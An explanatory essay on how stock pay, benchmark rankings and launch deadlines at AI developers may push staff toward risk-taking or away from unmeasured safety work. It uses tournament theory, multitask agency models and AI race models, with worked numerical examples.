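# How Capability Rankings and Release Targets Affect Risk-Taking by Staff at AI Developers

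## How staff at AI developers are judged and paid

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell products built on them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Alphabet's Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and SpaceX owns the business behind Grok. Microsoft sells AI services through its Azure cloud and under the Copilot name. Outsiders follow the competition among these companies largely through test scores and launch dates. Public leaderboards rank new models against old ones. A company whose model arrives late or ranks low can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival.

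Staff at AI developers have reasons to care about capability scores and release dates beyond any interest in the technology. Economists have long studied whether rewards tied to measured results change how much risk people take, and whether unmeasured work suffers. At an AI developer, the unmeasured work might be a safety test, and neglecting it could harm people who have never used the product. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because the companies publish little about how they judge individual employees, though they publish more about pay.

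### A model team with a rival and a deadline

Suppose forty people at a developer are preparing a new model. Their half-year review depends on whether they launch by 1 June and beat the best rival's score on a coding benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming problems.

Beating the rival is a goal of relative capability, which is how a model scores against rival models on benchmarks, leaderboards or user tests. If the rival releases a better model in May, the team drops to second place even if its own model has improved and it has made no mistakes. The launch date is a release milestone, a dated target for finishing, launching or shipping a model or product. The company's review uses relative performance evaluation, which judges a person or team against others instead of against a fixed standard, such as solving 70% of the problems.

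In mid-May the team's testers find that the model will sometimes help a user break into computer networks. A fix would take three weeks and lower the model's benchmark score by two points. Launching without it risks external harm, which is damage to people outside the company that its staff and owners do not fully pay for. If criminals use the model in August to lock up a hospital's records, the hospital bears most of that loss. The review covers the launch date and the benchmark score, both of which the fix would worsen, but it does not cover the hospital's loss.

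### How a company's goal reaches one engineer

A company's wish to lead the field can affect an engineer's pay in several ways. A performance rating is a manager's periodic judgement of someone's work. Ratings commonly influence bonuses, in cash or shares, and promotions to higher-paid grades. Managers control ratings, bonuses and promotions, so a company could in principle use them to reward safety work. No manager sets the value of the company's shares, which rises or falls for everyone who holds them, including both safety testers and engineers who work to raise capability scores.

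Status and resources are less well documented than pay. An engineer whose model tops a leaderboard gains a reputation that other employers can see, whatever the engineer's contract pays. Teams within a company also compete for time on the specialised chips that train models and for permission to hire. A researcher without chips cannot run the experiments that would earn the next good rating, so chip time may matter more to some researchers than a bonus. Companies have no general duty to publish how they divide chips or credit among teams, so without accounts from staff, it is only a reasonable guess that these rewards follow leaderboard results.

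### What ordinary staff receive

Stock is the best-documented form of pay at AI developers. OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. That is 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. Jacobs draws on figures that OpenAI gave investors and on a Wall Street Journal analysis.

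OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded an average of about $3.1 million per employee in pay and benefits in 2025, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), which draws on the subsidiary's accounts. The total included about $116.6 million in salaries and $225.1 million in shares for an average of 110 employees. Individual pay varies widely. The largest packages go to researchers who build the most advanced models, while sales, marketing and government-affairs staff in the London office earn less. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* also points out that the share figure is an accounting cost, not money that employees have received.

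None of this reveals what an employee must do to earn more. The closest public evidence concerns a round of special awards in August 2025. Mukherjee (2025), in *OpenAI offers millions in bonuses to 1,000 staff amid AI talent race*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI offered them to about 1,000 people in technical research and engineering, roughly a third of its workforce. The amounts ran from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million and depended on each person's performance, seniority and role. Recipients could choose cash or equity, and the awards vest quarterly over two years. (Vesting is the schedule or condition by which promised pay, usually shares, becomes an employee's own.)

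Very large awards at OpenAI were reportedly linked to individual performance, but what counted as performance has not been reported. It could have meant benchmark gains, shipped features, careful testing or a manager's general impression. The awards came as OpenAI launched GPT-5, but they look more like an incentive to stay than a reward for the launch, because they were paid over two years and Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers in the same weeks.

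Jacobs reports that OpenAI has also ended a rule that new employees had to work for six months before any of their equity vested. Most Silicon Valley companies use such a waiting period to limit turnover. Removing it probably has mixed effects on risk. A new employee who objects to a launch can resign in month four and keep some shares, and so gives up less by dissenting. But an employee can also collect part of the reward and leave before a problem appears.

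The terms of Anthropic's staff stock awards became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Ordinary staff receive restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. Most of these awards require the employee to complete four years of service and the regulator to declare the IPO registration effective, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. In the filing, Anthropic uses the accounting term "performance-based" for the registration condition, which does not depend on staff ratings or model scores.

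The four-year schedule matters because most of the workforce is new. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to the filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five employees had therefore worked there for less than two years, and those on the standard schedule still had more than half of their first award to earn.

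Competition in AI appears to have changed how Microsoft reviews ordinary staff. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* describes a memo in which Arun Ulagaratchagan, the executive in charge of Azure, announced larger stock awards for the strongest performers and formal conversations with managers for people who fall short. He explained the change by saying that "AI is reshaping how the world works, and competition has never been more intense." The memo, as reported, does not judge staff against a rival's score, and much of Azure's staff runs a cloud business instead of training models.

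None of these filings and press accounts includes a promotion rubric or review form for a model team at any company. The nearest thing is a list of company values. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists "Move Fast" first and "Focus on Long-Term Impact" second, but these values are not rules for grading staff. The review in the example above, which depends directly on a rival's score and a date, is therefore an inference about how such companies might work, though some team may use one just like it.

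### What executives receive, and for what

Executives' pay terms are easier to find than those of other staff, because companies listed in the United States must describe them each year in a proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. These terms are only weak evidence about staff. An executive whose pay depends on beating competitors in AI has a reason to press staff to do so, but the proxy statement does not record that pressure.

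Anthropic's executive awards resemble those of its staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, including $9.26 million in RSUs and $4.03 million in stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). The RSUs vest over time, and only if the IPO registration takes effect, Financial Express reports. His 2025 options vested monthly. Neither award's vesting conditions include a model release, a ranking or a safety result. By contrast, the chair of the trust that will elect most of Anthropic's board receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

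Meta comes closer to paying executives for AI progress. It calculates their annual bonus by multiplying salary by a target percentage (200% in 2025) and then by a company performance percentage. The board's pay committee chose the performance percentage by judgement, using four broad priorities, such as "Build awesome things", that had no set targets or weights. It chose 115%, and its reasons included the hiring of new AI talent and the formation of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI unit. It did not mention where Meta's models ranked. The 15 points above 100% added only about $300,000 to the bonus of Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who also received restricted stock units with an initial value of $22 million that year.

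Meta's newer awards are much larger and have no AI condition. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) describes options for four senior executives, 653,865 each, at exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. The options expire worthless unless the share price reaches those levels within five years. Reaching the highest price would require Meta's market value to rise roughly sixfold. When the share price is far below the exercise price, an executive gains a great deal from a breakthrough but loses little on the options from a setback, since they were going to expire worthless anyway. This gives executives a reason to favour bold bets of any kind, including on AI. The executives also hold ordinary RSUs, which lose value in a setback and so give them a reason for caution.

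Alphabet uses relative performance evaluation in the strict sense, but most of the companies it compares itself with do not make AI models. Its senior executives receive share awards that pay between 0% and 200% of target, depending on how Alphabet's total return to shareholders over three years compares with that of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms (Alphabet, 2026). The calculation does not include benchmarks or launch dates. For the three years to December 2025, Alphabet returned 203.65%, which put it at about the 93rd percentile. Anything above the 75th earned the maximum, so chief executive Sundar Pichai received about 1.35 million shares, twice his target. In February 2025 the company ended a cash bonus for senior vice presidents and moved its $2 million target value into these share awards. Pichai also has an award in units of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving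 car business, with a target value of $130 million. Boardroom Alpha reports that this award depends on how much Waymo's value per unit grows over three years, so although it is tied to an AI business, its goal is also financial.

Microsoft provides the plainest reference to competitive position. In its 2025 letter to shareholders, quoted by Windows Central, the pay committee credited chief executive Satya Nadella and his team with having "positioned Microsoft as a clear artificial intelligence leader". It listed the launch of Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications, among the accompanying results. The committee may not have tied pay to this lead by formula, however, and the following year's figures suggest that other factors moved the bonus. Nadella's pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million because falling Xbox revenue lowered his incentive measures, while every other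 division met or beat its targets, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*.

SpaceX's AI arm, which includes Grok, lost $1.2 billion in 2025, Semafor reported when the company filed its prospectus in May 2026. The prospectus describes an award to Elon Musk of one billion shares in 15 equal parts. To collect all of them, he must bring SpaceX to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a colony of a million people on Mars. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that data centres in space can also add to his pay. Of the reported terms, this is the closest to an AI milestone, but it concerns computing capacity, not the quality or timing of a model.

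Explicit AI goals with fixed weights exist mostly at companies that use AI or supply its hardware. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026 and found 58 companies, or 2%, that include AI in executive incentives. Only 12% of those, about seven companies, use a distinct AI metric. Batish and Gordon, in *AI as a Performance Metric*, cite Juniper Networks, a maker of networking equipment, which gave a 10% weight to a goal to win "the AI opportunity". Haggerty warns that a metric for deploying AI can reward a rollout even if the tools get little use. A release milestone has the same weakness, since a team can meet the date with a product that is not ready.

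Public records show very large stock holdings among staff. They also show that individual performance was a factor in at least one large round of awards, and that pay committees at Meta and Microsoft gave executives credit for AI progress. The records contain no rule that pays a model team for outranking a rival or launching on a set day.

### Why owning shares can slow people down or speed them up

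Even without such a rule, a model's capability relative to competitors' could affect every employee's pay through the company's share value. If a better model wins customers, and customers raise the company's value, each employee's stock gains from a high ranking. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models had slipped against competitors' in practical use, though he mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause. The link between ranking and share price is plausible, but nobody has measured how much individual engineers feel its effect.

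Companies usually argue that paying people in stock makes them careful, because someone who must hold shares for years will lose money if a rushed product fails later. Alphabet makes this argument in its proxy statement, and forbids hedging so that executives cannot protect themselves from a fall in the share price.

The argument depends on how soon staff can sell their shares. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so in practice staff can sell them only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion worth at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Dagens PS, and by March 2026 the valuation had reached $852 billion. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI then bought back another $7 billion of staff shares in August. Anthropic held a $4.66 billion sale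 in April. After its IPO, some holders will be able to transfer up to 10% of their covered securities on the first day of trading and a further 35% once the company has published its annual results, IBTimes UK reports. Staff have a reason to want the valuation to be high on each of these dates.

The financial incentive for staff to launch early depends on when they can sell their shares. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer on the model team holds $6 million in vested shares. Launching on 1 June without the fix would raise the share price by 10%, a gain of $600,000 for her, but would create some chance of a scandal next year that halves the price. If she can sell everything in July, she keeps the $600,000 however likely the scandal is. If she has to hold her shares through next year, the scandal would cost her $3.3 million, so on money alone she should prefer to wait if its probability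 is above about 18%. Having to hold the shares makes her more careful, but at a 10% chance of scandal she would still gain on average by launching.

A pending IPO can also encourage either caution or risk-taking. Anthropic's staff need the registration to take effect before their RSUs are worth anything to them, so they have a stake in avoiding both a safety failure that might delay it and a quarter in which their models fall behind. OpenAI has already put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because safety work had to progress further first, according to Dagens PS.

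In the engineer's calculation, the hospital's loss counts only to the extent that lawsuits or departing customers lower the share price. Companies' pay reviews are similarly limited to harm to the company. Meta's management looked for pay practices that might encourage "unnecessary risks that could threaten the company" and found none, and Alphabet's management applied much the same test with the same result. Because a share price cannot fall below zero, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, further damage to outsiders costs its shareholders nothing more, however long they must hold their shares.

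## What economic theory predicts about rank, deadlines and unmeasured work

Economists have modeled how people would respond to pay that depends on rank or a launch date. Their models start from the fact that an employer sees results but not effort. A benchmark score reflects both the team's work and luck, such as a training run that happens to go well. If pay depends on the score, luck makes staff income uncertain, and most people want extra money to accept that risk. Employers therefore look for ways to separate work from luck, such as comparing staff with rivals.

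### Why employers compare people at all

Suppose a team's AI model gains 10 points on a coding benchmark in a year. The gain could come from good work or from faster chips that every developer bought. If rivals with the same chips gained 12 points, a gain of 10 looks poor. Comparing the team with its rivals removes the effect of luck they all shared. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) concludes that competition among staff is useful only because such comparisons give the employer information.

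In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the general rule that someone's pay should depend on an additional measure if and only if it adds information about what that person did. A rival's score meets this condition even though the team doesn't control it, because it shows how hard the year was.

The case for relative performance evaluation is stronger when workers share more of their luck. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* considers workers who dislike risk and whose output depends on effort, private luck and a shock common to all. It finds that the best set of individual contracts outperforms the best tournament when there is no common shock, but that the tournament does better when the common shock varies widely enough. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz also favour relative evaluation when conditions are very uncertain,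 because rewards then adjust automatically as conditions change. AI developers probably face large common shocks, because they buy similar chips and read the same published research. They therefore have a better case for relative performance evaluation than many employers.

Comparison also has drawbacks. Holmström warns that people who work together may stop cooperating, or collude, once their employer ranks them against each other. He also advises against completely removing the effect of the oil price from oil executives' pay, because they would then make poor investment decisions. A similar problem could arise with safety. If an accident at one developer led governments to restrict every developer equally, all the companies would lose but their ranking would stay the same, so staff whose pay depends only on rank would lose nothing.

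### A contest between two people

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, set out the standard theory of the rank-order tournament, a contest in which rewards depend on finishing position and not on the size of the lead. Two workers compete. Each one's output, q, is the sum of a part the worker chooses, μ, and luck, ε:

q = μ + ε

The worker with the higher output receives W₁, and the other receives a smaller prize, W₂. Lazear and Rosen describe μ as a lifetime investment in skill, but it can also represent effort on one project. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

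A worker who is indifferent to risk keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. When the two workers are alike, this happens where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of effort. The term g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be almost equal. It matters because a little extra effort changes the result only when the contest is nearly tied.

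The size of the prizes affects whether people enter the contest, but only the gap between the prizes affects how hard they work. Effort falls as luck varies more. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g(0), the probability density at zero of the difference between two workers' luck, equals 1/(2σ√π). This is about 0.28 when σ is 1 and 0.14 when σ is 2. With a prize gap of 10 and an effort cost of ½μ², each worker supplies 2.8 units of effort when σ is 1 and 1.4 when σ is 2.

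Lazear and Rosen showed that with the right gap between prizes, workers who are indifferent to risk put in as much effort as they would if paid the full value of each unit they produced. Paying by rank is then the better choice when ranking workers costs an employer less than measuring how much each one produced. They used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though the person's skills have not. In their account, the president's salary is a prize that makes all the vice-presidents work harder. Promotion at an AI developer could work the same way without any written rule about rank, if managers tend to promote people whose models did well against rivals.

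### When staff can choose how much to gamble

Workers in this contest choose how hard to work but not how risky their work is. Lazear and Rosen's formula suggests that this restriction affects their result even for workers who are indifferent to risk, although they say in a footnote that it does not. Two equally good workers each win half the time however much luck is involved, and more luck lets both work less. In the example above, raising σ from 1 to 2 cuts each worker's effort cost from about 4 to about 1 and leaves the expected prize unchanged.

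Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002) finds that when contestants choose their risk as well as their effort, they take too much risk and do too little work. It also finds that rewarding the most moderate output instead of the highest can reverse this. The prediction assumes that contestants expect an even match. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), people who overrate their ability can take less risk than people who judge it accurately, because each believes he is the favourite and does not want luck to upset the result. Engineers who are sure that their laboratory is the best might therefore take less risk than Hvide's theory implies.

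Contestants who start from unequal positions have a more direct reason to care about risk. Suppose a team expects its model to score 2 points below the best rival's, and the gap between the two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team then has a 2.3% chance of finishing first. Switching to an untried training method would lower its expected score by another point but raise the standard deviation of the gap to 4 points, which would increase its chance of finishing first to 22.7%. If only first place is rewarded, and the team loses nothing by finishing 8 points behind instead of 2, it should switch.

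A team that expects to lead by 2 points has the opposite incentive to a trailing team and should avoid risk. With the familiar method, it wins 97.7% of the time. The untried method would cut its expected lead to 1 point and its chance of winning to 59.9%. Even if the untried method left the expected lead at 2 points, its wider spread of results would cut the chance of winning to 69.1%.

The advice for leaders is less secure when working faster also means making more mistakes. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) analyses a contest in which working faster raises both a contestant's best possible result and the expected loss from errors. These effects cancel on average, so working faster adds risk without changing the average result. Contestants who are behind always work faster than the efficient pace, while those in front may or may not, depending on the values assumed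 in the model. Contestants take more risk when they are closer together and when there are more of them, because a careful competitor in a close, crowded field has almost no chance of winning. The paper checks these predictions against biathlon races. For AI developers, the theory implies more haste when several companies have models within a point or two of each other than when one is far ahead.

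These results would change if every team in the top half received a reward. A team that expected to finish just inside the top half would then avoid risk to protect its position, as a leader does. Predictions about risk therefore depend on the rank needed for the reward and the rank the team expects to reach, and outsiders know neither for any team at an AI developer.

### Gambles that can hurt outsiders

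So far, only the score has been at stake. Suppose the trailing team will share $2 million if it finishes first. Switching to the untried training method raises its chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, which is worth about $408,000 to its members. Suppose also that the team has no time to test how the new method changes the model's behaviour, and that this creates a 1% chance of $500 million in external harm, or an expected harm of $5 million. If the team's members together own 0.1% of the company, and the company has to pay for all the damage, their share of the expected harm is $5,000. Their expected gain is about 80 times their expected loss, but the total expected harm is about 12 times their gain.

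The gamble may still be good for the public. Society gains nothing from the prize itself, because another team would otherwise win it. But users can switch to whichever model is best, so they benefit when the gamble succeeds and can ignore the new model when it fails. The familiar method improves on the rival's score by an average of 0.01 points and the untried method by 0.52, counting every failure as zero. If each point is worth more than about $10 million to users, the gamble is worth taking for the public despite the expected harm. The team would take it whatever a point is worth, because its reward does not depend on the users' benefit or on most of the harm.

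Employers want more risk-taking in some jobs than in others. Gürtler and colleagues use Baron and Kreps's distinction between "star" jobs, where a great success is very valuable and a failure does little harm, and "guardian" jobs, where good work is only slightly better than average work and bad work is disastrous. Inventing a training method looks like a star job and deciding whether a model is safe to launch looks like a guardian job, but one model team may do both. For employers who want careful staff, Gürtler and colleagues advise against basing bonuses and promotions on rank, and even advise withholding information about how staff compare. An AI developer can follow the first part of that advice but is unlikely to be able to follow the second, because the leaderboards that rank its models are public.

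Tournament theory directly predicts risk-taking with scores, not with safety. A team might try an unusual algorithm that has only a small chance of a high benchmark score but poses no danger. Skipping a security test can be dangerous without making the score any less certain. A plan that makes the score less certain also increases the safety risk when it is harder to test, or when the team makes time for it by testing less. Evidence from AI developers is needed to establish whether this is common, because the theory cannot.

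### Deadlines as thresholds

A release deadline can motivate a team much as a rival does. Lazear and Rosen showed that an employer can get the same effort by paying workers to beat a fixed standard as by paying them to beat a rival. A deadline can also encourage the same risk-taking as a contest. If a team's finish date is normally distributed around an average of two weeks late, with a standard deviation of one week, the team has a 2.3% chance of being on time. It has a reason to try an unreliable shortcut, which could raise that chance even if it makes the team later on average.

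A deadline also affects the decision to launch a finished model that has a known problem. Suppose an engineer receives a bonus B for launching on time. Launching creates a probability p of harm H that a delay would prevent, and she bears a share s of that harm. If she cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, she launches when

B > s × p × H

If an employee gets a $200,000 bonus for launching a product with a 2% chance of causing $50 million in harm, and she bears 0.1% of any harm, the expected cost of launching is $1,000 to her and $1 million to everyone. She launches, and would do so for any bonus above $1,000. She would have to bear 20% of the harm before the money alone made her hesitate.

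A 0.1% share is a generous assumption. An engineer with $6 million of stock in a company worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, owns about 0.0007% of it, so her part of the $1 million expected cost is about $7. A scandal could raise her cost by reducing the company's value by much more than the damage it has to pay for, but the reduction would have to be enormous to offset the bonus.

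Launching is still the right decision if three more weeks of use are worth over $1 million to customers and the company. But the engineer's pay would lead her to launch whether those weeks were worth $10 million or nothing.

Thresholds create a further problem because the whole reward depends on reaching them. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already reached the target, she may delay sales until the next month. A commission on each sale gives her the same incentive throughout. A developer could similarly replace the $200,000 bonus with one that falls by $2,000 for each day of delay. A 21-day safety fix would then cost the engineer $42,000 instead of $200,000. That is easier to accept, but still 42 times her $1,000 share of the expected harm.

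A single cut-off date should also put more pressure on some teams than others to skip a test. The pressure is greatest for teams whose chance of being on time depends on skipping it, since a team that is a month ahead of schedule can fix the problem and keep its bonus, and one that has already missed the date has no bonus to lose. If managers routinely move launch dates without penalty, however, B is close to zero and the inequality predicts very little.

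### Effort on work that nobody measures

Staff can neglect safety by spending their time on other work, without making any single reckless decision. Rewards for measured work tend to draw effort away from work that is valued but poorly measured, which economists call the multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom developed the standard theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), partly to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output.

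A small example shows how it works. An engineer divides her effort between capability work, t₁, and safety work, t₂. Her effort has a cost of

½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5 × t₁ × t₂

Because of the last term, the more she does of one task, the more tiring an extra hour of the other becomes. She enjoys or believes in both kinds of work, so she gains 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either. The company pays a bonus of b for each unit of capability work but none for safety work, which it cannot measure.

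She increases each kind of effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings her, which gives two equations:

t₁ + 0.5 × t₂ = 1 + b

t₂ + 0.5 × t₁ = 1

Solving them gives t₁ = ⅔ + (4/3)b and t₂ = ⅔ − ⅔b. The table shows the result for three bonus sizes. The last column omits the 0.5 × t₁ × t₂ term, so the two tasks no longer compete.

| Capability bonus | Capability effort | Safety effort | Safety effort if the tasks do not compete |
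|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |

At a bonus of 1, the engineer does no safety work, because she could spend that time earning the bonus. She still values safety work as much as she did before. When the tasks do not compete for her time, the bonus has no effect on safety.

The tasks could also help each other. If the cost term were −0.5 × t₁ × t₂, doing one task would make the other easier, and a bonus of 1 would raise safety effort from 2 to 2.67. Some work at AI developers may be like this. A tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning can improve both the model's scores and its safety, so a bonus for better scores would encourage people to build it. The tasks are more likely to compete in the three weeks before a launch, when the same people must either fix a security problem or tune the model for a benchmark.

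A company that understands these effects might still choose a larger bonus than is good for the public. In the example with competing tasks, each unit of bonus adds 4/3 units of capability effort and removes 2/3 of a unit of safety effort. Ignoring the cost of the engineer's effort, the company gains from a larger bonus if it values a unit of safety work at less than twice a unit of capability work. If most of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders, a unit of safety work could be worth as much as one unit of capability work to the company and five to society. A larger bonus would then benefit the company but leave society worse off.

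The obvious remedy is to pay for safety work too. With a bonus of 1 on each task, the engineer in the example would do 1.33 units of both. But employers can seldom measure safety well enough to do this. Holmström derives how strong a bonus on a single noisy measure should be, as a fraction of the full value of the work:

α = 1 / (1 + r × σ² × c″)

Here r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If r and c″ are both 1, a perfect measure should get full weight, one with a noise variance of 1 should get half, and one with a variance of 9 should get a tenth. Weight above these levels mostly adds risk for the worker, which the employer has to pay her to bear.

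Accident records are an especially noisy measure of care. Suppose a careless team has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year and a careful team has a 0.5% chance. The careless team will have a clean record in 99% of years and the careful team in 99.5%. If the company paid a bonus for a clean record, almost every team would receive it, and the company would learn very little about which teams had been careful.

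When an employer cannot measure one task well, it can encourage work on that task by paying less for the other. Holmström takes the extreme case in which a worker chooses only how to divide her time between two tasks, and the employer needs both but can measure only one. The best bonus is then zero, even for the task the employer measures perfectly. Work still gets done as long as people would do some of it without a bonus. Holmström suggests that BP's pressure for more aggressive oil exploration probably contributed to its Gulf of Mexico spill, since small delays in repairing backup systems can seem to carry little risk.

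People can also raise benchmark scores without doing anything useful. In another of Holmström's examples, the measure counts two activities equally but the employer values only one, and he calls the other "manipulation". A team can raise its model's score on a programming test by making the model better at programming or by tuning it to the particular problems in the test. The stronger the reward for the score, the more tuning the team will do. Tuning takes time that the team could have spent on safety, and it makes the model look more capable than it is.

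### Races between companies

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume would be very powerful and would transform society. Each team has a certain skill at building AI and can move faster by relaxing its safety precautions, which makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The same reasoning applies to any technology where the first developer takes most of the benefit and can gain speed by giving up safety (EA Forum, *AI race*).

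Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose, given what the others choose. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. More enmity between teams, meaning that each minds more if another wins, can also increase it. Their most surprising result is that the danger grows as the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

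A hypothetical example shows how information could have this effect. A company can launch two weeks earlier by skipping a safety test. Launching first is worth $1 billion to the company, and skipping the test adds $100 million to its own expected losses. Suppose it knows only that its one rival is equally likely to launch at any time in a 40-week period. Launching two weeks earlier then raises its chance of being first by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50 million, so it runs the test. If it learns that the rival will launch one week before its own planned date, skipping the test guarantees that it launches first. That is worth the full $1 billion, so it skips the test.

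Knowing the rival's date can also make the company more likely to run the test. If skipping the test cost only $40 million, the company would skip it whenever it knew nothing about the rival's date. Once it knew the date, it would usually find that two weeks made no difference and would run the test. The 2013 result therefore does not settle whether public leaderboards make the AI race more dangerous, which depends on how close the companies are and how much a failure would cost them.

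A later theory shows that developers can end up in a dangerous race even if every disaster harms only the company that caused it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models companies that race in pairs towards a large prize, each either following safety precautions or ignoring them. Ignoring them makes a company faster but creates a chance that it will lose everything it has gained. Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and leads to disaster half the time, and that earnings along the way are negligible beside the prize. If both companies are safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one is unsafe, its expected payoff is 0.75 and its rival gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each has an expected payoff of 0.375. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so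 both end up worse off than if they had both been safe.

At that speed, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that private and common interest conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies choose safety because the risk to themselves is too great. Below it, the companies in the race do better as a group by being unsafe. The range reflects only those companies' interests. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, unsafe development could be bad for society at risks far below 33%.

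Real developers may not be in a race of this kind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, since they can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation. If that is true of AI, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. The paper also suggests that companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A company in an endless race has a reason to be careful, because it has a future to protect, but it can still gain from haste when the gap between companies is small.

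Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and governments impose rules. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because customers struggle to judge how safe a complex AI system is. The pressures are weaker still for harm to people other than the customer, such as pedestrians endangered by a car with faulty brakes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this type on human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and say that direct evidence for such theories remains limited.

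All these theories treat each company as a single decision-maker, so they do not predict what an employee will do. A company in a desperate race could pay its engineers fixed salaries and leave launch decisions to someone with no stake in the date, while a company with no serious rival could still pay large bonuses for meeting deadlines. Employees also have different stakes from their company. Winning a market might be worth billions to the company and a few hundred thousand dollars to one of its engineers. The company's owners can spread their money across many firms, whereas an engineer may have her salary, shares and reputation all tied to one. But if the company fails, she can take her reputation to another employer, while its shareholders are left with their losses. The race affects her behaviour through the rewards and instructions the company gives her, and through her own wish to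 win.

### Conscience and fear of blame

The engineer in the deadline example cares only about money, but few people are like that. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven by profit in order to study a pessimistic case, but say they do not find this plausible even for companies. They note that technology workers have already shown that they care about the social effects of what they build.

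Concern for others can be added to the deadline inequality. If the engineer counts each dollar of harm to strangers as w dollars of her own, she launches when

B > (s + w) × p × H

With the earlier figures, an engineer who believes the risk is 2% refuses the $200,000 and delays the launch if w is above about 0.2, meaning that she gives strangers' losses more than about a fifth of the weight of her own. She would do this without any change in her pay. If she has persuaded herself that the risk is 0.2%, she would need to value strangers' losses at almost twice her own. A large bonus gives her a reason to believe the lower figure, though none of these theories includes that effect.

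Motives also matter in the multitask example. If the engineer gained 2 units of satisfaction from safety work instead of 1, a capability bonus of 1 would reduce her safety effort from 2 to 1.33 rather than to zero. The bonus still reduces safety effort among committed staff, but by less.

Fear of blame can restrain staff who have no such commitment. To refuse the $200,000 on financial grounds alone, the engineer would have to expect to lose about $10 million if the harm occurred, which is more than six years of the average stock pay reported at OpenAI. Losing unvested shares and a career might add up to that for a senior researcher, but probably not for a junior one. The company would also have to trace the harm to her. In a team of forty, where several people approved the launch and others wrote the faulty code, she might reasonably expect to escape blame.

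Staff can become too cautious when they are likely to be blamed for harm and receive no bonus for launching. Suppose launching on time is worth $500,000 to users and carries a 2% chance of $5 million in harm, or $100,000 on average. The launch is worthwhile, but the manager who has to approve it receives no bonus and would lose a job worth $3 million to her if the harm occurred. Approval costs her $60,000 on average and refusal costs her nothing, so she refuses. Lazear and Rosen similarly note, in the footnote that sets aside the choice of risk, that workers who dislike risk tend to favour strategies that are too cautious.

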